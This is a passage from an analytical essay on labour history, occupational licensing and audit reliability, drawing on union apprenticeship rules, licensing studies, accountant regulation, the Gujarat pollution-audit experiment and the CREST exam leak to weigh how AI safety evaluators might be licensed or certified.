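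The stonecutters did much worse. In the years before the First World War, a planing machine did the work of seven or eight men on average, and employers mostly had workers other than stonecutters run it. In 1898 Chicago's stonecutters demanded that employers keep four hand cutters for each machine, and after a ten-week strike they settled for two. In June 1899 they stopped the city's planing machines, leaving machinery worth more than $100,000 idle until after a building strike in 1900. Other cities banned stone cut by machine elsewhere. Much of the work still moved to the quarries, where the union was weaker, and more was lost to concrete and terra cotta. By 1915 about half the stonecutters had lost their trade.

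Glass-bottle blowers accepted the semi-automatic machine and lost few jobs, because it saved relatively little labour and demand for glass containers was growing. The Owens machine, which arrived around 1906, was fully automatic, so the attendant's skill didn't affect its speed. Blowers at the time earned three or four times as much as labourers, and employers had no reason to pay for skill they couldn't use. The union cut its prices for handwork from 1909, but this only delayed the job losses. The number of blowers and semi-automatic machine operators fell from nearly 10,000 in 1907 to about 1,500 in 1924.

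| Trade and machine | Labour saved | Who ran the machine | Union's main policy | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printers, Linotype | One operator did the work of four | Mostly trained printers | Accept the machine but insist on trained printers | Few |
| Bottle blowers, semi-automatic machine | Fairly low | Some blowers, but mostly specially trained operators | Accept the machine and organise its operators | Few |
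| Stonecutters, planer | One machine did the work of seven or eight | Mostly other workers | Restrict or ban the machine | About half |
| Bottle blowers, Owens machine | Very high | Mostly unskilled workers | Cut the price of handwork | Most |

Barnett concluded that a union could do little about the number of jobs a machine destroyed, which depended mainly on how much labour the machine saved, how quickly it spread through the trade, whether it still needed the old skill and whether demand grew. Unions did better at protecting the wages of those who remained. Four cases can't separate all these causes, but they are evidence against the idea that the printers succeeded by force alone, because the Chicago stonecutters were powerful enough to stop every planer in their city and this didn't save their trade.

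### Sons, outsiders and race

Some unions cared more about who entered than about how many. The rules of Sheffield's razor hafters, who fitted handles to razors, allowed only members' sons to join the trade. Webb and Webb call this custom "patrimony". A father could bring in his son without indentures, fees or a fixed term, and teach him as much or as little as he liked. Numbers were hard to limit because every craftsman thought he had a right to bring in his boy. Some Sheffield unions tried making members wait until they were 25 or 30 before taking a boy.

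The stonemasons' branches usually allowed one apprentice to every five or six men and required him to serve for five or seven years. But these limits applied only to outsiders. A mason could bring in as many of his sons as he wanted, sometimes six or seven, and almost all recruits came in this way. Union officials described the strict apprenticeship to inquirers without thinking to mention the sons, so anyone who relied on the rule book would have misunderstood the trade. The custom hardly reduced the number of masons, but it was very effective at keeping out boys from other families.

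In the United States, preference for relatives also kept Black workers out of trades that were already white. Some unions had openly barred them, and others didn't need to because their members recruited sons and nephews. A closed shop made this exclusion much worse, since a worker who couldn't join the union couldn't get the job. During the Second World War, the boilermakers' union had a closed shop at the Marinship yard near San Francisco but put Black workers into separate lodges with fewer rights. In 1944 the California Supreme Court ruled in *James v. Marinship* that a union couldn't have both a closed shop and a membership closed on racial grounds.

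The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned racial discrimination by unions and in apprenticeship programmes. In 1969 a federal appeals court applied it to an all-white union of insulation workers in New Orleans. The union considered only members' sons and close relatives, and members voted on candidates. The court upheld an order against these practices, even though the preference for relatives was not explicitly racial. After that, an American union could no longer defend such a preference simply by saying it treated all outsiders alike.

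### From the closed shop to joint apprenticeship

In 1947, Congress passed the Taft-Hartley Act, which banned the closed shop, an arrangement in which an employer could hire only union members. A union and an employer could still agree that workers must join after they were hired, unless state law forbade it. Construction unions kept some influence over hiring through hiring halls, which send workers to jobs but cannot legally favour members.

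Many building unions now train people through joint programmes, in which a union and a group of employers choose the apprentices and oversee their training. These are registered apprenticeships, approved by the federal government or a state agency under a system that dates from the National Apprenticeship Act of 1937. Employers can also register programmes without a union. *Registered Apprenticeship in Construction Built to Last* (2022) argues that apprenticeship suits industries like construction, where the work is highly skilled but firms are small and jobs come and go. A small builder who pays for a plumber's training alone may lose her to a rival, which is the problem Epstein thought guilds had solved. If both builders belong to a joint programme and pay into its fund, the rival has helped to pay for her training.

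Unions and contractors in the building trades put more than $2.5 billion a year into joint training centres, according to a 2025 letter from the Office of Rep. Magaziner. Some of the early unions' controls survive in these programmes, but the government also regulates the programmes. Federal rules still require a ratio of apprentices to qualified workers, though its stated purposes include supervision and safety. Programmes no longer have to set a fixed term and may instead let apprentices finish when they show they are competent. In March 2026, *US Department of Labor issues guidance on Registered Apprenticeship* announced a website that publishes programmes' completion rates.

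Apprentices in union programmes are more likely to finish. Srikanth, Baker and colleagues, in *Factors associated with construction apprenticeship completion in the United States* (2024), followed 335,212 construction apprentices who started between 2013 and 2023. By the end of the study, 38.4 per cent of union apprentices had dropped out, against 44.6 per cent of non-union apprentices. The odds of dropping out were 1.77 times as high for non-union apprentices after adjusting for trade, region, education and other differences. Bilginsoy (2003), in *The hazards of training*, also found that similar apprentices were more likely to finish in joint union-employer programmes.

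About a quarter of the apprentices in Srikanth and colleagues' study had completed their training, and more than a third were still in it. Excluding those still in training, 41 per cent of union apprentices had finished, compared with 32 per cent of the others. The trade mattered even more than the union. Nearly 59 per cent of roofing apprentices dropped out, compared with 20 per cent of those learning to install lifts.

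Frank Manzo of the Illinois Economic Policy Institute and Robert Bruno of the University of Illinois found a similar gap in a white paper for the Labor Department covering 2019 to 2022. *New White Paper Confirms Value of Jointly Trusteed Apprenticeship Programs in Construction* (2025), from the contractors' association MCAA, reports that 56 per cent of construction apprentices in joint programmes completed them, compared with 46 per cent in employer-only programmes. The white paper also found that 99 per cent of those who completed joint programmes earned a living wage, a far higher share than in employer-only programmes, according to the trade magazine Contractor. MCAA uses such findings in its lobbying. Manzo has also written for the Midwest Economic Policy Institute, whose board consists of Illinois contractors and labour representatives, according to The Daily Reporter (2021).

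The gap in completion appears in several data sets, so it is probably real. But nobody assigned apprentices to programmes at random, and joint programmes may attract or choose people who were more likely to finish anyway. They may also teach better, and in Illinois they spend almost twice as much per apprentice as non-union programmes. The gap in pay is harder to interpret. Some of it may reflect greater skill, but unions also negotiate higher wages, and they are stronger in places where everyone earns more. None of these studies tested whether graduates of joint programmes did better work.

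Joint programmes do not seem to shut out women and minorities as the old craft unions did. The Economic Policy Institute's *Measuring diversity in construction apprenticeship programs* finds that women, Hispanic workers and workers of colour are more likely to enter and complete union programmes than non-union ones. But large differences remain in the industry as a whole. Public News Service (2023) reports that Black Americans are more than 12 per cent of the workforce but only 9 per cent of registered apprentices. In Srikanth and colleagues' data, 53 per cent of Black construction apprentices dropped out, compared with 38 per cent of white ones.

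## When does licensing raise quality, and when does it only raise prices?

A licence keeps outsiders away by law, whereas boilermakers did it by refusing to work with them. In theory, a minimum standard can raise quality in a trade whose customers can't tell good work from bad. Economists who looked for this effect have often found higher prices but only occasionally better work. The cases where work improved matter for AI evaluation, because its customers are less able than most to judge what they buy.

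### How hidden quality drives out good sellers

Suppose used cars range evenly from worthless to excellent, only the owners know how good their cars are, and any buyer would value a car at one and a half times what its owner does. Every car ought to be sold, but *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed that none would be. At a price of $1,000, owners offer only the cars that are worth less than $1,000 to them. The average car on offer is therefore worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, who won't pay $1,000 for it. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them.

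Akerlof listed several remedies, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, and a brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by going elsewhere. Neither suits AI safety evaluation very well, because an evaluator couldn't pay for the damage if a model it had passed helped someone make a weapon, and a developer may be content with a test that missed something. Akerlof also warned that these remedies can concentrate power, which causes harm of its own.

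### Ten evaluators and a minimum standard

An invented example shows what a licence can do. Ten evaluators each offer one audit, and the audits are worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 to a buyer. Better evaluators can get better jobs elsewhere, so each will only do the audit for at least 0.8 times its value. Buyers can't tell the evaluators apart, so they pay the average value of the audits on offer.

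With all ten evaluators in the market, the fee is 5.5. The grade 7 evaluator needs 5.6, so grades 7 to 10 leave. The average, and so the fee, falls to 3.5, and grades 5 and 6 leave. Grade 4 leaves when the fee reaches 2.5, grade 3 when it reaches 2, and grade 2 when it reaches 1.5. Only grade 1 remains, doing an audit worth 1 that costs 0.8, so the total surplus is 0.2.

Now suppose the law bars anyone below grade 6. The average audit is worth 8, which is just enough to keep the grade 10 evaluator, so all five qualified evaluators stay. Their audits are worth 40 in total and cost 32, so the surplus is 8. No other single minimum grade produces as large a surplus. If the minimum were 5, the lower average would drive out grades 9 and 10, and the surplus would be 5.2.

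With a bar at 9, the fee rises to 9.5, but only two evaluators remain and the surplus falls to 3.8. The table also includes a case in which buyers can see quality and pay each evaluator what the audit is worth.

| Rule | Who works | Fee | Total surplus | Grade 9's gain | Grade 10's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bar | Grade 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bar at 6 | Grades 6 to 10 | 8 | 8 | 0.8 | 0 |
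| Bar at 9 | Grades 9 and 10 | 9.5 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Buyers can see quality | All ten | 1 to 10 | 11 | 1.8 | 2 |

If the two best evaluators ran the licensing board, they could raise the bar from 6 to 9 and together earn 3 more, while grades 6 to 8 would lose 7.2. Grade 9 would earn more with the bar at 9 than if buyers could see exactly how good she is, because she would get the same fee as grade 10, whose work raises it. The two could truthfully say that the average audit had improved from 8 to 9.5, and a regulator who looked only at the audits that still took place would agree.

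In a theoretical analysis in 1979, the economist Hayne Leland found that minimum standards make some markets work better, but that a profession setting its own standard will probably set it too high. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, he thought licensing was most likely to help where buyers care a great deal about quality, where they won't buy much less when the price rises, and where good work costs little more to provide than bad. He also accepted that certification would probably work even better.

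The example assumes that better evaluators need higher fees. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Michael Metzger found that Leland's case for licensing doesn't always hold if better sellers have lower costs. The assumption seems reasonable for AI evaluators, since people who are good at testing models could often earn more by building them. But some good evaluators may care enough about safety to work for less, and they would stay in the market when the fee fell.

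Buyers in the example break even under every rule, because they always pay what the average audit is worth. The finance professor Jonathan Berk and a co-author built a fuller model of charlatans in skilled professions and concluded that standards leave customers worse off. Berk told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018) that customers already pay less in a trade that contains charlatans, and that using standards to force the charlatans out reduces competition and raises prices. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the study covered doctors, lawyers, accountants, financial advisers and estate agents.

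This argument holds only if customers know roughly how common charlatans are and bear the harm from bad work themselves. With AI audits, much of that harm could fall on the public.

### Required training and voluntary certificates

The discussion so far has assumed that each evaluator's quality is fixed, but licensing can also make people train. *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing* (Shapiro, 1986) models sellers who decide how much training to get. If customers can't see training, sellers have too little reason to pay for it, and a compulsory minimum may leave society better off overall. Customers who value quality highly tend to gain at the expense of those who would have chosen a cheaper service. But if customers can see how much training a seller has, licensing makes some people worse off and nobody better off.

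A developer can easily see from an evaluator's CV how long she trained, but it has more trouble telling whether the training taught her anything useful. Shapiro's argument therefore supports a compulsory apprenticeship only if the licensing body can judge training better than the developer can.

Friedman thought certification answered nearly every argument for licensing. If customers know too little to choose, a certifier can tell them who has passed a test and still let them hire whom they like. Certification also limits what the trade can charge, because customers will turn to uncertified people if certified ones become too scarce and expensive. He admitted that private certifiers may earn too little to do as much checking as people would be willing to pay for, because customers can pass on the findings for free.

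Friedman's argument holds for the ten evaluators when a certificate covers grades 6 and above. The surplus is 8.2, slightly more than under a licence, because grade 1 can still work as well. If the certifying body raises its bar to 9, customers can turn to the other eight evaluators, as Friedman expected, but they can't tell them apart. The better ones leave in turn until only grade 1 remains, and the surplus falls to 4. A second body that certified grades 6 to 8 would bring it back to 8.2. Certification therefore protects buyers best where rival certifiers can compete, or where buyers have some other way to judge people without certificates.

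Harm to outsiders can reverse the ranking and make licensing better than certification. If a grade 1 audit misses dangers that cause a loss of 3 to the public, certification at grade 6 yields only 5.2, while a licence at the same grade still yields 8.

Friedman chose medicine as his main case because he thought the argument for licensing was strongest there. Nearly every American state licensed only graduates of approved medical schools, and the American Medical Association's council in effect decided which schools were approved. During the Depression the council wrote to the schools to say they were admitting more students than they could train properly, and within a year or two every school had cut its numbers. After 1933 many doctors fled Germany and Austria, yet the United States admitted no more foreign-trained doctors to practice in the next five years than in the previous five.

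Friedman also blamed licensing for slowing changes in how doctors worked. The Association opposed group practices that patients paid for in advance. Hospitals needed interns, and interns could qualify for a licence only at a hospital that the Association's council had approved. This gave the Association leverage over hospitals, which it could use to obstruct the group practices.

He didn't think the Association's leaders were deliberately raising their own incomes. Many sincerely believed they were protecting standards. At a meeting of lawyers, one of his colleagues compared strict admission rules to a ban on any car worse than a Cadillac. A lawyer in the audience liked the comparison and said the country should accept only Cadillac lawyers.

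### Trades that only some states license

Most early research on licensing measured licence holders' incomes. Fewer studies measured the quality of their work, and the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *How Does Occupational Licensing Affect US Consumers and Workers* (2020) found no definitive link between licensing and better service in the research up to that point. Such research is difficult because licensed workers may differ from unlicensed ones in ways unrelated to the licence.

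Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, avoided part of this problem by comparing states instead of individuals. Minnesota, for example, licenses dental assistants, but Wisconsin doesn't. Using a national survey that has asked about licences since 2015, they checked whether an occupation differed in states where more of its workers were licensed, after allowing for general differences between states and between occupations.

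By one set of estimates, licensing an occupation raises hourly wages by 15 per cent and reduces employment in it by 29 per cent. Workers spend about 0.4 more years in education and enter the occupation about 1.1 years later. Overall, licensing reduces the occupation's surplus, its total value to workers and customers, by about 12 per cent.

Kleiner and Soltas infer from wages, hours and employment that customers value licensed work more, enough to offset about 80 per cent of the price rise from licensing. They don't observe quality directly, and the figure depends on how readily customers switch to other services. If customers switch as little as Kleiner and Soltas considered plausible, the extra value offsets only about a quarter of the price rise. Their estimate of customers' overall loss is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

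The loss to workers is clearer. Higher wages repay only about 60 per cent of what the required training costs them, and workers bear about 70 per cent of the total loss. Trades still often ask for licensing, but the people who ask are already in the trade. If the law exempts them from the new requirements, they get the higher wages without paying for the training.

Licensing mostly deters people who are young or likely to change occupation. The number of workers aged 25 or under fell by 48 per cent. Kleiner and Soltas also sorted workers into four groups by how often people like them switch occupations. Employment fell by 51 per cent in the most mobile group but hardly changed in the two least mobile groups, presumably because getting a licence isn't worthwhile for somebody who may leave in three years. Licensing could therefore harm AI evaluation, which needs people from fields such as biology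 and cybersecurity, some of whom won't want to stay.

The employment estimate is less secure than the wage estimate. When Kleiner and Soltas compared only similar occupations within the same state, the fall in employment shrank to about 8 per cent and lost statistical significance, while the wage effect barely moved. They also admit they don't fully understand why states license different occupations. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung's *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?* (2019) compares neighbouring counties on either side of state borders and puts the reduction in workers at 17 to 27 per cent. Licensing probably keeps a substantial number of people out, though perhaps fewer than 29 per cent.

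These averages come from occupations that some states license and others don't. Customers appeared to value licensing more in occupations that more states license. Kleiner and Soltas extend this trend to estimate that licensing adds about 50 per cent to what customers will pay in occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine, and nothing in those that no state licenses. They conclude that licensing doctors and lawyers probably does more good than harm. This is an extrapolation, since no state lets unlicensed doctors practise for comparison. It is also weak evidence about AI evaluators, whom states may have left unlicensed only because the trade is new.

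The study leaves out harm to third parties, which is the main reason to consider licensing AI evaluators. Kleiner and Soltas calculate that licensing would break even if outsiders gained about as much from the required training as customers do. They think this is implausible for most of the occupations they studied. An incompetent barber, for example, rarely hurts anyone except the customer.

### Home repairs and online reviews

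Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied whether customers care about licences when they hire tradespeople online, using records from a large American home-improvement platform. The records covered more than a million customer requests from 2015, according to the building-trade magazine JLC. The platform took time to verify licences, so the researchers could see how customers' choices changed once a licence appeared on a worker's profile.

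The licence made little difference to customers, who cared much more about reviews and prices. Farronato and colleagues also compared states with stricter and looser rules for the same kinds of work. Under stricter rules, fewer workers competed for each job and prices were higher, but customers didn't leave better reviews and weren't more likely to use the platform again.

This is good evidence that strict licensing didn't make customers happier, but weaker evidence about safety. A homeowner can give five stars to an electrician whose wiring starts a fire ten years later. Reviews would be an even worse guide to AI evaluators, because the reviewer would usually be the developer that commissioned the work.

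### Midwives and mothers' deaths

The best evidence that licensing can improve quality comes from American midwives. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) uses death records from 1900 to 1940, when 22 states and at least a dozen towns and cities began requiring midwives to have licences. It compares deaths from pregnancy and childbirth before and after each state's law with deaths in states that hadn't changed their rules.

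Midwife licensing laws reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 per cent. On average, about 650 mothers died for every 100,000 live births in this period, so the laws prevented roughly 50 deaths per 100,000 births. Midwives attended perhaps 40 per cent of births before the First World War. If only their patients benefited, those women's risk of dying fell by about 18 per cent.

Better hygiene in general could have produced the same pattern. But Anderson and colleagues found no connection between the midwife laws and deaths from tetanus or from bacterial infections unrelated to childbirth, which better hygiene should also have reduced. The original pattern also held after they allowed for each state's own trend and for the quality of its water and milk.

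This case is unusually informative for two reasons. Most women gave birth at home with one attendant, so a death could be linked fairly directly to that person's work. Midwives had also been entirely unregulated, so the researchers could measure the effect of introducing licensing, whereas most modern studies of health care can measure only a small change to rules that already cover everyone involved.

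The requirements for midwives were often modest. Mississippi had no examination and judged applicants on their character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor in difficult cases, while California, Washington and Wisconsin required a diploma and an examination. An official in South Carolina said midwives were taught mainly what not to do, along with simple rules of cleanliness. Even simple rules could save lives, because about half of maternal deaths at the turn of the century came from childbed fever, an infection that attendants could carry on their hands.

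The campaign for these laws was partly self-interested. Doctors competed with midwives for patients, and many wanted to abolish midwifery altogether. They blamed midwives for childbed fever, although studies from the time found that mothers died more often under doctors than under trained midwives. Many midwives were Black or foreign-born and had little political influence. A licensing law can evidently improve quality even if some of its supporters have selfish reasons.

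Anderson and colleagues report mixed results from other research on health and care. Air Force recruits who grew up in states with strict rules for dentists had no healthier teeth than other recruits, though strict rules seemed to raise the price of basic dental work. Some states barred nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) from prescribing certain drugs. The ban made children's check-ups more expensive but had no detectable effect on infant deaths, which suggests that states could relax it safely. Rules for child care, however, reduced the number of centres but improved the care in those that remained.

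A new licence can also expand a trade. Kiser (2024) studied states that began to license midwives without nursing degrees between 1989 and 2021. Home births rose by 20 to 30 per cent, with little sign of an effect on the health of mothers or babies. The licence presumably gave clear legal status to midwives who had lacked it. AI evaluators might want something similar, such as a licence that protects them from legal threats when they probe a company's model.

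### Teachers, and licences as signals

Teaching shows what can happen when a test measures something other than the job. *Does Teacher Testing Raise Teacher Quality?* (Angrist and Guryan, 2008) compared American states that required new teachers to pass a standard test with states that didn't. Testing was associated with higher pay but not with stronger educational backgrounds. It also seemed to reduce the share of new teachers who were Hispanic. Educational background is a poor measure of teaching, so the tests may have had benefits that the study missed. Still, every applicant has to spend time and money on a test, and good applicants with other options may be the first to give up.

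Licences may help some disadvantaged workers who get them. Akerlof pointed out that employers who can't judge applicants individually may judge them by race, and that a credible qualification gives employers a better basis for judgement. Blair and Chung found evidence of this in *Job Market Signaling through Occupational Licensing*. Women and minority workers with licences had smaller wage gaps with white men than those without. Black men gained particularly from licences that people with serious criminal convictions couldn't hold, apparently because the licence showed employers that they had no such convictions.

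An evaluator from an unknown university might benefit in the same way from an examination that anyone could sit. A compulsory apprenticeship would help her much less, because she would first have to be hired by the employers who underrated her. The study compares only people who are already working, so it leaves out those who never got a licence.

### Which trades gain from a licence

Midwifery suggests some conditions under which a licence is likely to improve quality. The harm was severe, and officials counted it every year. Experts already knew how to prevent much of it, and the precautions were easy to teach. Families choosing a midwife could rarely find out how many of her patients had died. Child care is partly similar, because parents can't watch what happens during the day.

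In home repair, by contrast, customers could read reviews, and stricter rules mostly raised prices. The dental studies suggest that tightening an existing licence does less good than introducing a first one, perhaps because the earlier rules have already removed the worst practitioners. Both findings come from only a few trades, so they can only suggest where licensing might help.

Long training requirements are another warning sign if they have little connection with danger. The Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, found that Michigan required 45 days of training for ambulance technicians, 420 for barbers and 1,095 days of education and experience for contractors who install heating and ventilation ducts. A stronger trade association is a more likely reason than safety for training barbers nine times as long as ambulance crews.

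Whether licensing raises quality also depends on how licence holders are policed after entry. According to an Econlib article, licensing agencies are generally keener to prosecute unlicensed workers than to discipline licensed ones. The article adds that licensed professionals are reluctant to report each other, and are more likely to get into trouble for breaking rules that limit competition than for harming customers. Such a system checks professionals once, at the start of their careers, and then protects them from competitors who might have given them a reason to keep improving.

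As with midwifery, the quality of AI evaluation is hard to see and poor work can do severe harm, but AI evaluation has no equivalent of the yearly count of mothers' deaths. A dangerous ability that an evaluator misses may come to light only in a disaster, or never, so a licensing board could run for years without learning whether its requirements had made anyone safer.

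## Does licensing auditors make their audits more reliable?

A company that hires an auditor may only want a favourable report, whereas a homeowner who hires an electrician wants good work. An audit can therefore fail because the auditor misses a problem, or because she finds it and doesn't report it. Training and examinations can help her find more problems, but they don't change who pays her. Accountants, pollution auditors and security testers all work under entry rules, and their experience gives some idea of how much such rules can improve audits.

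### An extra year of study for accountants

In the United States, only a certified public accountant (CPA) may audit a public company's accounts. State boards of accountancy license candidates who meet education, experience and ethics requirements and pass a four-part national examination set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The value of this licence also matters for AI because California's AB 1405 will let licensed accountants follow their own profession's rules on competence and independence.

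The education requirement used to be 120 semester hours of college courses, or about four years. In the 1980s several companies failed soon after their auditors had approved their accounts, and Congress held hearings. Hoping to avoid new federal regulation, the Institute offered reforms in the name of "self-regulation". In 1988, 84 per cent of its voting members backed a rule that from 2000 new members must have 150 hours, which adds roughly a fifth year of study. People who already held a licence didn't need the extra year. Florida had adopted a 150-hour rule for its licence in 1983, and all 54 American licensing jurisdictions eventually did the same.

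States adopted the rule at different times, so Barrios (2021), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, could compare universities in states that had adopted it with those in states that hadn't yet. The rule reduced the number of first-time exam candidates by about 15 per cent. The number had risen by 21 per cent in the year before the rule took effect, presumably because students hurried to avoid it.

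Strong candidates stayed away as well as weak ones. The number who passed all four parts at one sitting fell by 10 per cent and the number who failed all four fell by 14 per cent, but the difference between these declines was not statistically significant. Barrios points out that deterring people who would have failed anyway does not improve quality. Some people who fail all four parts at first presumably pass later, but the loss of strong candidates is still a bad sign.

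Barrios then followed the careers of more than 17,000 CPAs in 11 states using their online CVs. He compared people of the same sex who had started work in the same year, some under the rule and some not. Those with the extra year weren't promoted faster, didn't become partners sooner and didn't stay longer with their employers. Supporters of the rule had also promised better writing and more commitment to public accounting, but he found neither.

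Promotion is an imperfect measure of an auditor's quality, since an accountant may become a partner by keeping clients happy. But Barrios shows that his career measures correlate with better audits at the state level. They also reflect some differences in education, since accountants with master's degrees were promoted faster than those without. His results are good evidence that the fifth year did little for accountants' careers, but weaker evidence that it did nothing for their audits. They also can't show whether the licence itself is useful, because he followed only CPAs.

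The fifth year of study may have done little because most states let candidates fill it with almost any subject. Oklahoma's first bill required graduate courses, but it failed after lobbying by four-year universities, which couldn't offer them. The extra year was also hardest on people with less money. *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets* (Sutherland, 2023) reports that entry fell 13 per cent more among minority candidates than among others, and links the gap to family income and the availability of financial aid.

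States have largely stopped requiring a fifth year of study. Chicago Booth's *Have We Been Overtraining Accountants?* describes new routes that let candidates replace the extra credits with experience. The usual route requires a four-year degree, two years of work instead of one, and the same exam. *States overhaul 150-hour rule* (Hagy, 2026) reports that only a few states had yet to change their rules by late June 2026. Missouri's new route opened on 28 August, and the mayor of Washington, D.C. signed a similar bill that month, subject to review by Congress (Hagy, *D.C. mayor signs pathways bill*, 2026).

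These changes make accountants' training cheaper and more like an apprenticeship, because candidates earn a salary in the extra year instead of paying fees. An apprenticeship can evidently lower the barrier to a trade if it replaces something more expensive, but it would raise the barrier for AI evaluators, who currently need no qualification.

### Why auditors stopped checking each other

Accountants responded to the failed audits of the 1980s by making it harder to join their profession. After the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, Congress chose closer supervision instead. Enron had hidden large debts while its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and slightly more from other work for it. Andersen's auditors already had licences, so a harder examination would probably not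 have helped.

At that time the large firms checked each other's work through a peer review programme that the profession ran. Deloitte reviewed Andersen and reported, about a month after Enron's bankruptcy, that Andersen's quality control system met professional standards. Auditors know what to look for in another firm's work, but they also have reasons to be lenient. Another firm will soon review their own work, and a scandal at one large firm makes investors doubt them all.

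The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit corporation, to supervise the auditors of public companies. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) notes that the board decides who may perform these audits, conducts investigations and sets fines. Under the Act, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, appointed the board's five members. Only two of them could be accountants, whereas dentists controlled North Carolina's dental board.

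The Act restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited, but companies still chose and paid their auditors. Three former SEC chairmen testified that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

Andersen's collapse also left four very large firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, which audit nearly all of the biggest American companies. Multinational companies need an auditor with staff in dozens of countries, and few firms have them. The CPA licence isn't the main reason for the concentration, since it doesn't limit the number of firms. But concentration makes any power to expel auditors less useful, because a regulator might hesitate to expel a firm that deserved it. If the regulator banned one of the four, a large bank would have three left to choose from, or fewer if some of them already sold it services that an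 auditor may not provide.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best test of what happens when companies no longer choose or pay their auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hires an audit firm, whose staff visit three times and measure pollutants in the wastewater and the air.

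The entry rules were fairly strict on paper. Each audit team had four members, with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology. At least two of them needed a year's experience. The state's pollution regulator recertified teams every two years and could withdraw a certificate for inaccurate reports. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row.

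Yet everyone involved agreed that the audits were unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors probably weren't taking all the readings.

For the 2009 and 2010 audits, Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks, in unannounced visits called back-checks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000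 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the other factories to see how auditors behaved under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from their boilers, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously low.

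The table compares the two systems. "Just below the limit" means between 75 and 100 per cent of it.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | Random assignment |
| Who paid, and how much | The factory, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |
| Soot and dust: auditors' readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
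| Soot and dust: back-check readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, though the soot and dust readings suggest that some auditors were still inventing numbers. Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is consistent with the regulator saving its harshest penalties for factories far above the limits. The size of the reduction depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

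Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the legal limit at a factory under the new system than at one under the old. Its certificate was equally valid under both, so the difference must have come mainly from how the work was assigned, paid for and checked. The three-year limit on auditing the same factory hadn't solved the problem, presumably because the factory also chose the next auditor. This is a reason to doubt that rotation alone would make company audits much more reliable.

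Certification clearly wasn't enough to produce good audits in Gujarat, but it may well be necessary. Every auditor in the experiment had a certificate, so Duflo and colleagues couldn't compare them with uncertified people to see whether certification helped. Someone who didn't know how to take a water sample might have got it wrong however she was paid.

Duflo and colleagues also could not tell which of their changes mattered most, because they tested them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that money had an effect of its own. Audit firms also became more accurate at factories under the old system after a recent back-check at one of them. Both findings are more tentative than the main results because neither relies on random assignment.

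An AI developer that hires its own evaluator is in much the same position as these factories. Developers could also pay evaluators from a common pool, but back-checks would be harder to arrange. The colleges could measure the same chimney with the same equipment, whereas a second AI evaluator would need the same access to the model as the first and a precise record of what the first one did. Even then, two competent evaluators might honestly disagree about whether a safeguard was good enough.

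### Security testers and the leaked examinations

Penetration testers try to break into a client's computer systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Clients often want to hear about these weaknesses, because a real attack would hurt them. A licensing exam can do more good in such a trade, because incompetence is a bigger danger than dishonesty. Testers face more pressure to play down problems when the client mainly needs a clean report to satisfy someone else.

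CREST, a British non-profit body governed by an elected executive, accredits testing firms and certifies individual testers. Its exams have three levels, the lowest aimed at people with about two years of regular experience and the highest at those with five or six. Testers must recertify every three years to show that their knowledge is current. Membership is generally optional, but for years the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) required testers in its CHECK scheme to pass exams from CREST or one of a few similar bodies. CHECK covers tests of government systems and critical infrastructure, so a private certificate served as a licence for that work.

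In August 2020, people found hundreds of files about CREST's examinations on two public websites, some with the branding of NCC Group, a large testing firm and CREST member. Muncaster's *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* describes the year-long inquiry that followed. An investigator from outside the industry interviewed 22 people and found problems with 25 of about 400 files, which included notes that candidates had written from memory after their examinations. He concluded that some NCC Group employees and candidates had broken CREST's code of conduct and confidentiality agreements on two occasions between 2012 and 2014.

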